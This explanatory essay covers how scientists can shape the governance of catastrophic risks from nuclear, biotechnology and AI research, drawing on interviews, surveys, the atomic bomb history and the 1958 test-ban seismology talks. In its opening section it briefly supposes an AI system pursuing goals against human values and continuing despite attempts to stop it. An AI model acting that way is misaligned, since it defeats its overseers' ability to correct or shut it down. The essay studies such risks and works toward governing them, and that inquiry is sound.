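# Involving scientists in the governance of catastrophic risk from new technologies

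## Catastrophic risk from new technology, and where scientists can affect it

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of sustained, wide-scale loss of life and damage to civilisation across the world. Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, use nearly these words for risks that humans create, as opposed to asteroids or volcanoes. Other writers set a minimum death toll. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, found thresholds of 10 million deaths, 10% of the world's population (about 800 million people today) and 25%, with no agreement on which to use. The US Congress's definition, in the U.S. Code (2022), has no numerical threshold and covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".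 A separate term, existential risk, covers outcomes that end in human extinction.

An emerging technology is one still in development, whose uses and effects are not yet settled. Nuclear weapons were an emerging technology around 1940, and a nuclear war could block out sunlight and disrupt food production worldwide. In biotechnology, companies now sell DNA to order, and a careless or malicious buyer could use it to make a dangerous virus. In artificial intelligence, a common worry is that a system could pursue goals at odds with human values and be capable enough to continue despite attempts to stop it. This worry is mainly about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of the work in these fields is dual-use research, which means its results can be used for both good and harm.

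Governance means all the rules, norms, standards and incentives that steer a technology, whether or not a government sets them. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes governance as the way technologies are "shaped and steered", with regulation as only one part. Self-governance is the part that researchers or firms set for themselves without being legally required to.

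### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer early, when its effects are hardest to foresee. By the time people can see the effects, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge called this process entrenchment, and energy supply was one of his examples. Planners assume generous growth in demand, to be safe, and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks right. After this cycle repeats a few times, a smaller and more varied system looks like the risky choice.

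Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* separates the dilemma into two conditions, knowledge of a risk and control over it. At the research stage, knowledge is at its worst because nobody can put a firm probability on an unprecedented event, but control is at its best. Public funders can attach conditions or withhold money, a pause is feasible, and the researchers are few enough to know one another and argue the matter out. Early researchers therefore have more influence than their laboratory roles suggest. Nathan and Hyams concluded from interviews, however, that these researchers often disregard their influence while scientists in adjacent fields take up the issue, a pattern they called Collingridge misalignment.

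Collingridge's dilemma is an argument that early researchers can change how a technology turns out, but it doesn't show that they would change it for the better. Collingridge did not conclude that scientists should direct the technology. As Genus and Stirling recount, he thought experts too optimistic, too technical, and too close to the large organisations that commission their work. He wanted societies to keep several options open, prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, and share power among groups with different interests, each holding a veto.

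Parson also thinks the dilemma is overstated for many hazards, because new products usually cause harm through materials and pollutants that regulators already understand. But Parson places AI and synthetic biology among the hard cases, where one name covers many different activities and the harm depends on what people choose to do with the technology.

### From idea to law

A technology typically passes through an idea, a grant, an experiment, a publication, a product and a law, though not always in that order. The atomic bomb is among the best-studied examples. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) traces it to 1933, when the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that neutrons might drive a chain reaction, in which each atomic event sets off more than one further event. Szilard kept quiet because of the military uses, but a scientist can keep an idea secret only while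 others lack a finding they need to reach it. Over the next six years, only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, had the same idea. Then in January 1939 news spread that uranium atoms could split, and Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week.

Szilard had also taken out a secret patent in 1934. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's case study for the institute, concludes that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

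At the grant step, scientists apply for funding and also review applications, advising on what to fund and under what conditions. Parson adds that a public agency's decisions can lead privately funded laboratories to follow. Funding for the atomic bomb came late. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote the letter that later won President Roosevelt's support, but Ord writes that the American work then languished in a badly run committee, whose head filed away a British report that was well ahead of it. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. The United States spent about $15 million on the project in the three years before it made a major commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

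The researchers who run an experiment choose its materials and containment, and decide whether to go ahead. Nathan and Hyams describe how, in 2011, researchers studying the spread of influenza altered the H5N1 virus so that it could pass between ferrets. Critics feared that the virus could escape from the laboratory, and the researchers replied that the critics overstated the risk. A moratorium, an agreed or ordered pause on a line of research, applies at the experiment stage. Molecular biologists observed a voluntary moratorium before their 1975 conference at Asilomar in California.

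Publishing a result makes it available to everyone, and some true information creates a risk merely by spreading. Such a risk is called an information hazard. In early 1939 Szilard persuaded some physicists to withhold results on fission, but Joliot-Curie declined, and on 22 April his team published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later Germany held a secret meeting about fission, and a project in its war office began immediately afterwards. In its summary, MIRI attributes the start of weapons programmes in several countries to the French publication.

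Once a technology becomes a product, firms decide whether to release it, whom to supply and what to check before supplying them. Scientists who work for these firms can still press for safeguards, but customers and investors now have a stake in the technology, and it becomes entrenched. Parson gives the example of gene-editing kits that sell for about $200. Once hobbyists can buy the capability, if no one intervened earlier in the research, people can only hope that no harm results.

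In lawmaking, scientists mostly advise. As Sundaram puts it, a scientist may be "an authority" on a subject without being "in authority" over it. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes how the centre's researchers have advised policymakers. They answered an open call for evidence on AI from the House of Lords, and ran a workshop for parties to the Biological Weapons Convention after asking an insider what the negotiations could realistically achieve.

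People disagree about how much such advice can achieve. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report in which Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that Szilard and other Manhattan Project scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco was not fully convinced by the strong version of the lesson, that only decision-makers reliably affect decisions, but accepted a weaker one, that anyone who wants influence needs a good understanding of the institution concerned.

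### Research culture as governance

Scientists make most of these choices before any legislature acts, and Sundaram bases an argument on that fact. People tend to picture science as either unregulated or controlled from above. Leaving extreme risks to the market cannot work, since no insurer could pay out after human extinction. At the other extreme is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, that some future discovery will by default destroy the civilisation that makes it. Bostrom considers remedies including extensive surveillance and a global authority able to act decisively, though he concedes that these might not be desirable all things considered.

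Sundaram replies that both pictures leave out the scientists. Their training, the expectations in their laboratory and their sense of responsibility towards the world all affect which experiments happen and how. If governance is whatever shapes and steers a technology, then research culture is already governance, and law is only one form of it. A narrow view also makes governance seem limited to approving or blocking a technology, when much of the useful work is in redirecting it as it develops.

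Sundaram's best evidence comes from community laboratories, where amateurs practise biology outside universities. Writers on catastrophic risk have worried about lone amateurs engineering pathogens there. Her own research, which included interviews with members, found that many laboratories require people to accept a code of ethics before joining. It also found screening of applicants and rules requiring people to work in pairs or groups. In 2020 laboratory leaders and safety experts produced a shared biosafety handbook.

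This is good evidence that norms exist, but weaker evidence that they hold under pressure. Sundaram acknowledges that the laboratories want to be seen as responsible, and they also operate under national biosafety law, so it is hard to say how much effect the culture has on its own. Norms also bind only those who accept them, and a single refusal ended Szilard's secrecy campaign. If one laboratory could cause the catastrophe, a norm that 99 in 100 accept may not be enough, and this seems to be the real disagreement between Sundaram and Bostrom. Sundaram's case is much stronger for hazards that take many people to create.

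### Four roles and three remedies

Scientists who go to government have to decide what role to take. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) argues that scientists choose whether, when and how to engage, and that their choice has consequences for both science and policy. The book describes four idealised roles, illustrated by different responses to a visitor who asks where to eat. The pure scientist explains what makes a healthy diet. The science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers any question the visitor asks. The issue advocate steers the visitor to one favourite restaurant. The honest broker describes all the restaurants and leaves the choice to the visitor.

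In the case of dangerous virus research, the pure scientist publishes and stays out of the policy debate. The arbiter tells a committee how often laboratories of a certain type have accidents. The advocate presses for a ban. The broker presents a ban, a licensing scheme and tighter containment as options, with the likely consequences of each.

Pielke considers open advocacy healthy in a democracy, but he objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who presents a political preference as if the science required it. In *SERIES*, an online introduction to the framework, he adds that arbitration and brokering are best left to committees, because individuals have biases and rarely know everything relevant to a policy.

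Sheila Jasanoff, reviewing the book for American Scientist (2008), found the scheme too simple, because the line between questions of fact and questions of value moves as knowledge grows, and widening the options does not always serve the public. Britain's Warnock report of 1984 set a 14-day limit on embryo research, allowing regulated experiments before that point and none after, and in Jasanoff's view it helped by closing options off. Her objection is especially relevant to catastrophic risk, because anyone who calls for a moratorium is trying to remove an option. That makes them an issue advocate in Pielke's terms, though they may well be right.

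Three kinds of remedy aim to bring more scientists into these roles: training, institutional incentives and bridging roles. Training teaches researchers about the risks of their field or how policy works. Institutional incentives change which work advances a researcher's career. For instance, the United Kingdom's national assessment of university research gives credit for effects on public policy. Bridging roles are posts or organisations that connect researchers with policymakers. One example is the policy fellowship, which places a researcher in a government or legislative office, or in policy work outside government, for a fixed term.

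The remedies probably depend on one another. Rios Rojas and colleagues regard courses as useful but not essential, since many academics learn policy work by doing it. Sundaram points out that doctoral students in the natural sciences rely on a supervisor for money, materials and direction. A student may therefore finish an ethics course concerned but still have no say over the next experiment.

### Three levels of effect

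A remedy can succeed by getting scientists to take part, changing policy, or reducing the risk. Participation is the easiest to show, because we can count the people hired, placed or consulted. The count still needs a comparison, since a fellowship will attract researchers who wanted to work in policy anyway.

Policy changes are documented, but laws and budgets have many causes, so scientists' influence on them is hard to isolate. Roosevelt's government set up a uranium committee after hearing from Szilard and Einstein, so their approach had an effect. But according to MIRI's summary, the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. "Impact" is also loosely defined. The indicators of policy impact that Rios Rojas and colleagues list range from a researcher gaining new skills to a new bill in Parliament, so a claim of "impact" could mean either.

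It is even harder to tell whether the risk fell, because the event in question almost never happens. Sundaram and Mani note that Covid-19, even at 20 million deaths, falls far short of the 10% threshold. The 1918 influenza killed at most about 5.4% of the world's population. The Black Death passed the threshold, but in the fourteenth century. A period without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that a reform worked. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of occurring each year. The chance of fifty years without one is about 61%. If a reform cuts the yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance of fifty years without a catastrophe rises to about 95%, which is only about 1.6 times as likely as without the reform.

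Parson makes the same point about reviews of risky research. Experts assessed early recombinant DNA work, and later the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. The research went ahead without disaster, but that outcome is equally consistent with careful management and with luck. The evidence is better in fields such as civil aviation, where small failures are common enough for operators to learn something from them about large ones.

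A fair test therefore compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the result can differ by level, as it did for Szilard's secrecy campaign. Scientists took part, and many sensitive results stayed out of the journals. The practice of open publication changed for a while, until Joliot-Curie's refusal largely ended the effort. According to MIRI's summary, Szilard probably slowed the German bomb project in expectation. But the German programme fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons, so the delay may have made little difference to the risk.

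## Why scientists stay out of policy

The idea of Collingridge misalignment comes from fifteen interviews that Nathan and Hyams held with researchers in AI and biotechnology. The journal received their paper in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out, so the interviews predate the AI systems that most people now know. Nathan and Hyams interviewed scientists because writers on catastrophic risk had seldom asked scientists for their views on governing it.

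The interviewers looked for informative people rather than a representative sample. They began with their own contacts and those of colleagues, asked these people to suggest others, and then filled gaps in seniority, field, location, gender and policy experience. More than a third of the interviewees were at the top of their field. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology. Two thirds were men, and four fifths worked in the United States, with the rest in the European Union. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes.

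Nathan and Hyams analysed the transcripts using reflexive thematic analysis, in which the analyst labels passages with codes, revises the codes while rereading, and groups them into themes. For example, several interviewees described scientists as neutral, though in different words. "Scientist neutrality" became a code, which later included narrower codes such as scientists describing themselves as engineers. Hyams then checked and challenged the draft analysis. Because the method relies on judgement, other researchers might have drawn different themes from the same transcripts.

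### Four themes from the interviews

The most striking theme for Nathan and Hyams was the engineering mindset, a focus on understanding and building things that crowds out interest in policy. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing" and would have preferred not to think about it at all. An epidemiologist considered governance important but left it to people with a passion for it.

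Nathan and Hyams see this mindset as a positive enthusiasm for research, which rewards curiosity with steady feedback, while politics can look irrational and slow. If they are right, lectures on responsibility won't achieve much, because some of these researchers already accepted that governance matters. To attract them, policy work would have to offer some of what research does, such as a well-defined problem and visible results.

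Many interviewees described their colleagues as indifferent or hostile to governance, yet had detailed opinions of their own on publication rules for dangerous findings, encrypted screening of DNA orders, and legal personhood for advanced AI. Nathan and Hyams call this pattern exceptionalism and offer two explanations. Scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another, so each concerned researcher feels alone. Or most scientists may be indifferent, and the study drew in the few who are not. Nathan and Hyams don't choose between these, but the remedy depends on which is right. If scientists are hiding their concern, publishing a survey of their opinions might be enough to make them speak up, whereas changing indifference would require different incentives or different hires.

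The evidence for Collingridge misalignment is limited, consisting mainly of interviewees criticising fields next to their own. A researcher familiar with the norms of DNA synthesis was "amazed" that people who design new proteins had no such norms. A computer scientist said that the developers of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task about as well as a person) know that someone must build institutions to control it, but think "it's somebody else's job". Counterexamples included a researcher in artificial life who worried directly about misaligned AI and a biologist who had helped set up the gene-synthesis industry's screening consortium. Establishing the pattern would require asking a technology's developers and researchers in neighbouring fields the same questions about it, which Nathan and Hyams did not do.

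Interviewees mostly assumed that researchers must help to govern their own work, because only they understand it. One biologist said that his field had no great desire to govern itself, but "we can't get anyone else to govern us". An AI expert warned that self-government could put foxes in charge of the chicken coop. Interviewees also doubted that scientists today would reach an agreement like the one made at Asilomar on recombinant DNA. One thought that biologists had concluded from the technology's good safety record that there had never been anything to worry about. Only one interviewee, a scientist working for the European Commission, raised the idea that everyone affected by a technology might have a say in it.

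Interviewees explained the behaviour of their fields mainly by incentives, especially money. Technical work pays best, and one interviewee described people with technical expertise who tried policy in Washington and then left for salaries in California. Interviewees criticised universities much less. When pressed on what might make the technology safer at this stage, a senior academic who also had a role in private AI development hesitated before answering, "you could regulate big tech". One interviewee did criticise academic incentives, saying that if someone warns that a destructive technology is within easy reach, academics will want to explore it, and their attention makes the information hazard worse.

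The last theme, norms and persuasion, covers motives beyond self-interest. A biologist who had improved governance by finding arrangements that suited everyone said he never tried to convince anybody. When Nathan pointed out that something must have convinced him in the first place, he conceded the point. Fashion matters as well. Predicting what a DNA sequence does would greatly help in screening DNA orders, but one interviewee said that funders prefer "sexier" work. A few interviewees said that effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can, keeps people working on governance.

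Nathan and Hyams suggest that funding bodies add catastrophic risk to the rules they already attach to grants. Existing programmes for responsible research tend to leave it out or treat it as a security matter, and scientists often see those programmes as imposed from outside. Nathan and Hyams also suggest teaching the Collingridge dilemma more widely, reviving the role of the public-facing scientist, examining academic incentives more critically, and finding out what makes effective altruism attractive. They offer these as ideas for further work and did not test them.

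### The view from the policy side

In an earlier study, *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) looked at the policymakers' side of the relationship. They interviewed sixteen people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and civil society groups. The interviews ran from late 2019 into 2020, overlapping with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

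Many of these people were sceptical of existing governance. In early 2020, a United Nations official who led on health security said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several expected reform only after a disaster. They blamed competition between states and ordinary overwork, and one compared legislators to single parents with three jobs. Nathan and Hyams sorted the obstacles and opportunities by level.

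| Level | Obstacles | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | None new | Individual action; help for non-governmental organisations |
| Institutions | Short-term incentives; policy language; reform momentum; neglect of the topic | Policy language; reform momentum; possibly institutional reform |
| Society and economy | Economic competition; strategic competition | None |

Policy language and reform momentum can each help or hinder scientists' involvement in policy. Talk of "global catastrophic risk" scares some senior officials, so one interviewee preferred "tail end risk mitigation", which sounds closer to what officials already do. Even a very small individual action can have an effect. One interviewee persuaded a senior congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which led to a significant sum for research on the ethics of one such risk. The interviewee said the member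 of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it.

The policymakers were most hopeful about work outside government. One biotechnology expert dreamed of "supplementary spaces that create bridges between regulation and scientists", just below the level of formal decisions. Another wanted incentives for academic and industry scientists to work on solutions with policymakers, because work on biosafety policy does little for profits or tenure. The policymakers did not spontaneously suggest new institutions within government, such as a commission for future generations. So they tended to look for reform in the research world, while the academic who wanted to regulate big tech looked for it in government and industry. A bridging role would suit both groups, perhaps partly because neither would have to change its own institution very much.

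Samples of fifteen and sixteen are too small to show how common each reason is. If ten out of fifteen randomly chosen researchers held some view, the true share in the whole field could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to about 90%, and Nathan and Hyams did not choose at random. Small samples are better for finding out which views exist. A view held by one researcher in ten will come up in about four out of five random samples of fifteen.

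### Whether the reluctance persists

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a summer 2024 survey of researchers who had recently published AI papers. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. This supports the idea that scientists care more than their colleagues suppose.

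There are two reasons for caution. When respondents wrote about what worried them most, nearly a quarter of the answers were about how other people use AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues saw some sign of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for its use. The survey also has a selection problem like that of the interviews, because those who replied were probably more interested in such questions than those who did not. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the responses analysed come from about 4% of the 99,516 people invited.

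Concern about AI in general is also different from concern about catastrophe. When asked for their single biggest worry, only about 3% of respondents named existential risk, which O'Donovan and colleagues call a corrective to the prominence of such risks in public debate. The figure is low partly because they coded related answers separately. Adding the categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment would bring the total to about 12% at most. The question also leaves out respondents who rank catastrophe second.

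*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports very different answers, given by 25 leading researchers in interviews in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers asked a different question, a year later, and chose people for their prominence, many of them at the leading companies. Still, the academics in this group were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. If that difference holds generally, AI no longer fits Collingridge misalignment well, because the people with the most direct influence on frontier AI models would be among those who take the more extreme scenarios most seriously.

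Scientists have long supported engagement in policy in principle, but fewer take part. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2015, 87% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought scientists should take an active role in policy debates. *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate* reports that 58% of scientists worldwide, across disciplines, are willing to engage in climate advocacy and 29% already do so. Gerald Singh of the University of British Columbia and colleagues found a similar gap among environmental researchers, according to Northern Arizona University's *Scientists eager to engage on environment but still hesitate, research shows*. Confidence played a large part. Researchers who thought they were good at outreach did more of it, and bad experiences put others off.

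Lack of time and career rewards are recurring barriers. In *Benefits of public engagement in research and barriers to participation*, a UK-based survey of academic scientists and support staff, 81.2% named lack of time as a barrier, 77.6% lack of money, and 58.8% lack of support or recognition from their institution. Almost everyone who reported a barrier had done some engagement, so these figures describe what hinders people who already take part and may not explain why others never start. Public engagement also differs from policy work, and *University scientists' willingness to participate in public engagement* (Beets, Calice and colleagues, 2025) notes that different activities require different skills and resources. However, *Researcher engagement in policy deemed societally beneficial yet unrewarded* (Singh, Farjalla and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 634 established researchers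 and 458 students about policy engagement itself, also found a lack of reward.

Lack of skill is probably easier to fix. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) asked members of scientific societies how willing they were to take communication training, on a scale up to 100. University scientists scored 77 for the most popular kind of workshop, and company scientists scored 65. Policymakers are also part of the difficulty. In a 2024 survey by the journal Nature, 80% of respondents thought that policymakers lacked sufficient understanding. *State and Local Policymakers' Engagement with Neuroscience to Improve Health Policy* reports 2025 surveys in which about a third of US state legislators and local elected officials feared that neuroscientists would push a political agenda. A similar share worried about impractical information or unfamiliar language.

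In the United States, fear of the government has become another reason for scientists to keep quiet. SciOPS, a survey programme at Arizona State University, asked a nationally representative sample of academic scientists about changes since January 2025. It found that 55% had edited keywords in research proposals and 85% called the changes in science policy "very negative". Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* adds that 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful what they said in public, and more than a third had abandoned plans to research a topic. Science's *Trump's 'fear factor'* (2025) describes how Rebekah Tromble, a social scientist, launched a programme to advise scientists facing harassment but announced it quietly for fear of losing its funding.

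Scientists remain reluctant to take part in policy, though their reasons seem to have changed. Nathan and Hyams heard about boredom and curiosity, while respondents to later surveys cited lack of time, lack of recognition and, in the United States, political fear. Most of these surveys cover scientists in general or environmental researchers. The evidence is weakest on the scientists most relevant to catastrophic risk, such as virologists who work with dangerous pathogens, and on how many AI researchers have ever advised a government.

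### Does advocacy cost credibility?

Many scientists also worry that the public will stop trusting them if they take a position. John Kotcher, a communication researcher, told Eos that scientific culture exerts "a lot of normative pressure against anything that could be construed as advocacy" (*Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*). *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the worry is justified.

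They wrote six Facebook statements for a fictional climate scientist, Dr Wilson, and ran a randomised experiment on a nationally representative sample of US adults. As PsyPost lists them, the statements were:

- a recent scientific finding
- the risks and effects of climate change
- the pros and cons of several policies
- a general call for action
- a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants
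- a call to build more nuclear power plants

*Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article in The Conversation, reports that Dr Wilson's credibility suffered only when he called for nuclear plants, and that most types of advocacy did not noticeably reduce trust in the wider scientific community.

This is encouraging, but it is only one reaction to one post by a fictional man. The nuclear result also matters for catastrophic risk, because scientists in that field who want a policy change will often ask for something specific and contested, such as a moratorium. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, warned colleagues not to treat it as a "green light" to say anything without considering the repercussions.

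Involvement in party politics is more dangerous. In October 2020 Nature endorsed Joe Biden for US president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) measured the effect in an online experiment in summer 2021. Half of the participants read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot and a link, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang analysed the answers of 3,885 people who supported either Biden or Donald Trump.

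Among Trump supporters, trust that Nature was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and trust that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. These are large effects for a short message. Biden supporters' trust that it was informed rose by only 0.11, and their view of its impartiality did not clearly change. Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus and let them choose the source. Among Trump supporters, 37% of the control group asked for Nature's article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Trump supporters' trust in US scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 standard deviations for being informed and 0.16 for being unbiased. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement had changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

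To check whether participants were only reacting to a reminder of politics, Zhang had asked them beforehand how likely they thought it was that Nature had endorsed a candidate. Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who had been sure of it. This suggests that they revised their opinion of the journal because they had learned something new about it. Zhang measured the effect only minutes later, so it may have faded.

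The two experiments don't contradict each other, since Kotcher and colleagues tested support for policies and Zhang tested support for a candidate. *Endorsements vs. information* reports a third experiment, from October 2020, on endorsements of the Covid-19 vaccine. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, then a leading US government infectious-disease expert, raised people's intention to take the vaccine by 5.5 percentage points, with no difference between the parties. Trump's endorsement lowered it by more than 9 points and split people along party lines. Fauci was speaking on his own subject, and people apparently saw him as a doctor. By the following spring, the intention to vaccinate had become strongly partisan.

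That change suggests that scientists do better to speak early, before the parties have taken sides. A policymaker in Nathan and Hyams's earlier study gave the same advice for a different reason, saying that it is rarely possible to make a difference once political positions have hardened.

In a study published in 2025, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and found that in most countries most people trusted scientists and wanted them to engage more in society and policymaking. But people can favour involvement in general and still dislike particular forms of it. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that 81% of people in Germany agreed in April 2020 that political decisions about the coronavirus should be based on science. They were much more divided over whether scientists should get involved in politics, and disapproval of such involvement grew during the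 pandemic.

### The democratic objection

Even if scientists can take part without losing trust, some people think they should not have much more influence than they do now. Scientists are not a cross-section of the public. Of the AI researchers who answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 81% were men and 93% had a graduate degree. One policymaker whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed objected to policy "shaped by the lived experiences of a few".

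Researchers and the public differ widely on some questions about AI and only slightly on others. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers in their study, who came from 92 countries, with British respondents to an official survey. Of the researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, against 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought that AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, against 36% of the public. However, both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers were if anything stricter than the public about requiring the creator's permission to use training data, although a quarter of the public had no opinion. An adviser drawn from these researchers might describe the dangers much as the public would but still be too willing to accept them.

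Scientists also have a financial interest in the growth of their field, because their grants and salaries depend on it. In the same survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. Many researchers see the problem themselves, since a majority of all respondents thought industry has too large a role in setting research priorities.

A subtler concern is that experts turn choices about values into technical questions. A virologist can estimate how likely one of the altered influenza viruses is to escape from a laboratory, but has no special authority on how much risk of escape is worth accepting for a better understanding of pandemics. A panel of virologists that declares a level of risk "acceptable" has answered both questions. Politicians often let this happen, and some policymakers in the 2021 study blamed their own side for deferring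 too much to technical knowledge. An interviewee at the European Commission said its foresight exercises help by bringing out the values built into the specialists' approach, and that politicians then take decisions they might otherwise have left to the specialists.

The public and researchers also disagree about when the public should be involved. *Public Perceptions of Science* (Kimmerling and Klein, 2025) found that 61% of Americans wanted the public to have a say in whether and how new discoveries enter society. UCL's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) found that AI researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning after the main research choices have been made. If Collingridge was right, changing course is hard by then. Many Americans seem to expect this attitude from scientists. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Engagement* (2026), 70% thought that scientists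 want to move the public towards views that follow the science, but only 53.3% thought that they want to engage with people's ethical and social concerns.

Scientists who stay out of policy still make decisions that the public has no vote on, such as which virus to alter or which model to train. For some hazards, only the specialists know that there is anything to decide, so the warning has to come from them. The objection that their involvement is undemocratic is much stronger after the warning, when someone has to decide how much risk to accept and on whose behalf.

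## Nuclear test bans: scientists as technical negotiators

Before governments began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, they sent scientists to find out whether a country could cheat undetected. Fallout had made testing a public issue. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. Instruments can easily detect an explosion in the air or the sea. But in September 1957 the United States exploded a small bomb, codenamed Rainier, under the Nevada desert, and all the radioactive debris stayed underground. Other countries could detect a test like that only from the shaking of the ground, which could be mistaken for an earthquake.

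### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the only method of telling explosions from earthquakes that experts accepted in 1958. It relied on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, which travels through the Earth much as sound does through air. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. Background vibration often hides the first movement, and the method proved very unreliable.

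In the 1960s, seismologists found a better way to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, by comparing waves that pass through the Earth's interior with waves that spread along its surface. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as an explosion's. About 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 or more could be identified as earthquakes from their depth or location alone, because they were over 30 kilometres deep or over 25 kilometres out to sea. Comparing the waves could identify the rest.

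Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the smaller the explosions monitors must detect, the more events they will record that could be either earthquakes or tests. In 1958, the only way to resolve these ambiguous events was to send inspectors, who the Soviet Union feared would spy. The seismologists' estimates therefore largely determined how many inspections the West would demand and whether the Soviet Union could accept a treaty.

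### The 1958 Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts in April 1958. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, but then agreed to the meeting. The Soviet side saw it as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, but the US State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

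The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, with data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts and thought existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more.

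Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's, but they disagreed about how to handle the unidentified events, which they estimated at 20 to 100 a year. The West wanted to inspect every suspicious one, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

Formal negotiations opened on 31 October. The United States had carried out more underground explosions that month, two of which gave useful seismic data. In January 1959 the American negotiators told the Soviet side that Penney's network would identify explosions reliably only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like 5-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity, a technique called decoupling, could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. A government panel under Lloyd Berkner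 thought a tenfold reduction more likely.

Opponents of a ban now had a scientific argument. The physicist Edward Teller, who promoted nuclear weapons development, had already complained that the conference ignored deliberate evasion. He compared cheats to bootleggers, who have "a great advantage" over the police. But Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban, presented the decoupling theory in Geneva with Latter. Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned". They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to get round it. They also dismissed the new seismic data because the Americans had not used the seismometers the conference had recommended. Some of their other criticisms had more substance, such as that few stations were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. In the end, each country's experts wrote separate conclusions.

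Romney's figures turned out to be badly wrong. He had estimated that 100 to 500 of the confusing earthquakes would occur in the Soviet Union and China each year, and by the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. One of his errors concerned the relation between magnitude, *m*, and explosive yield in kilotons, *Y*:

*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*

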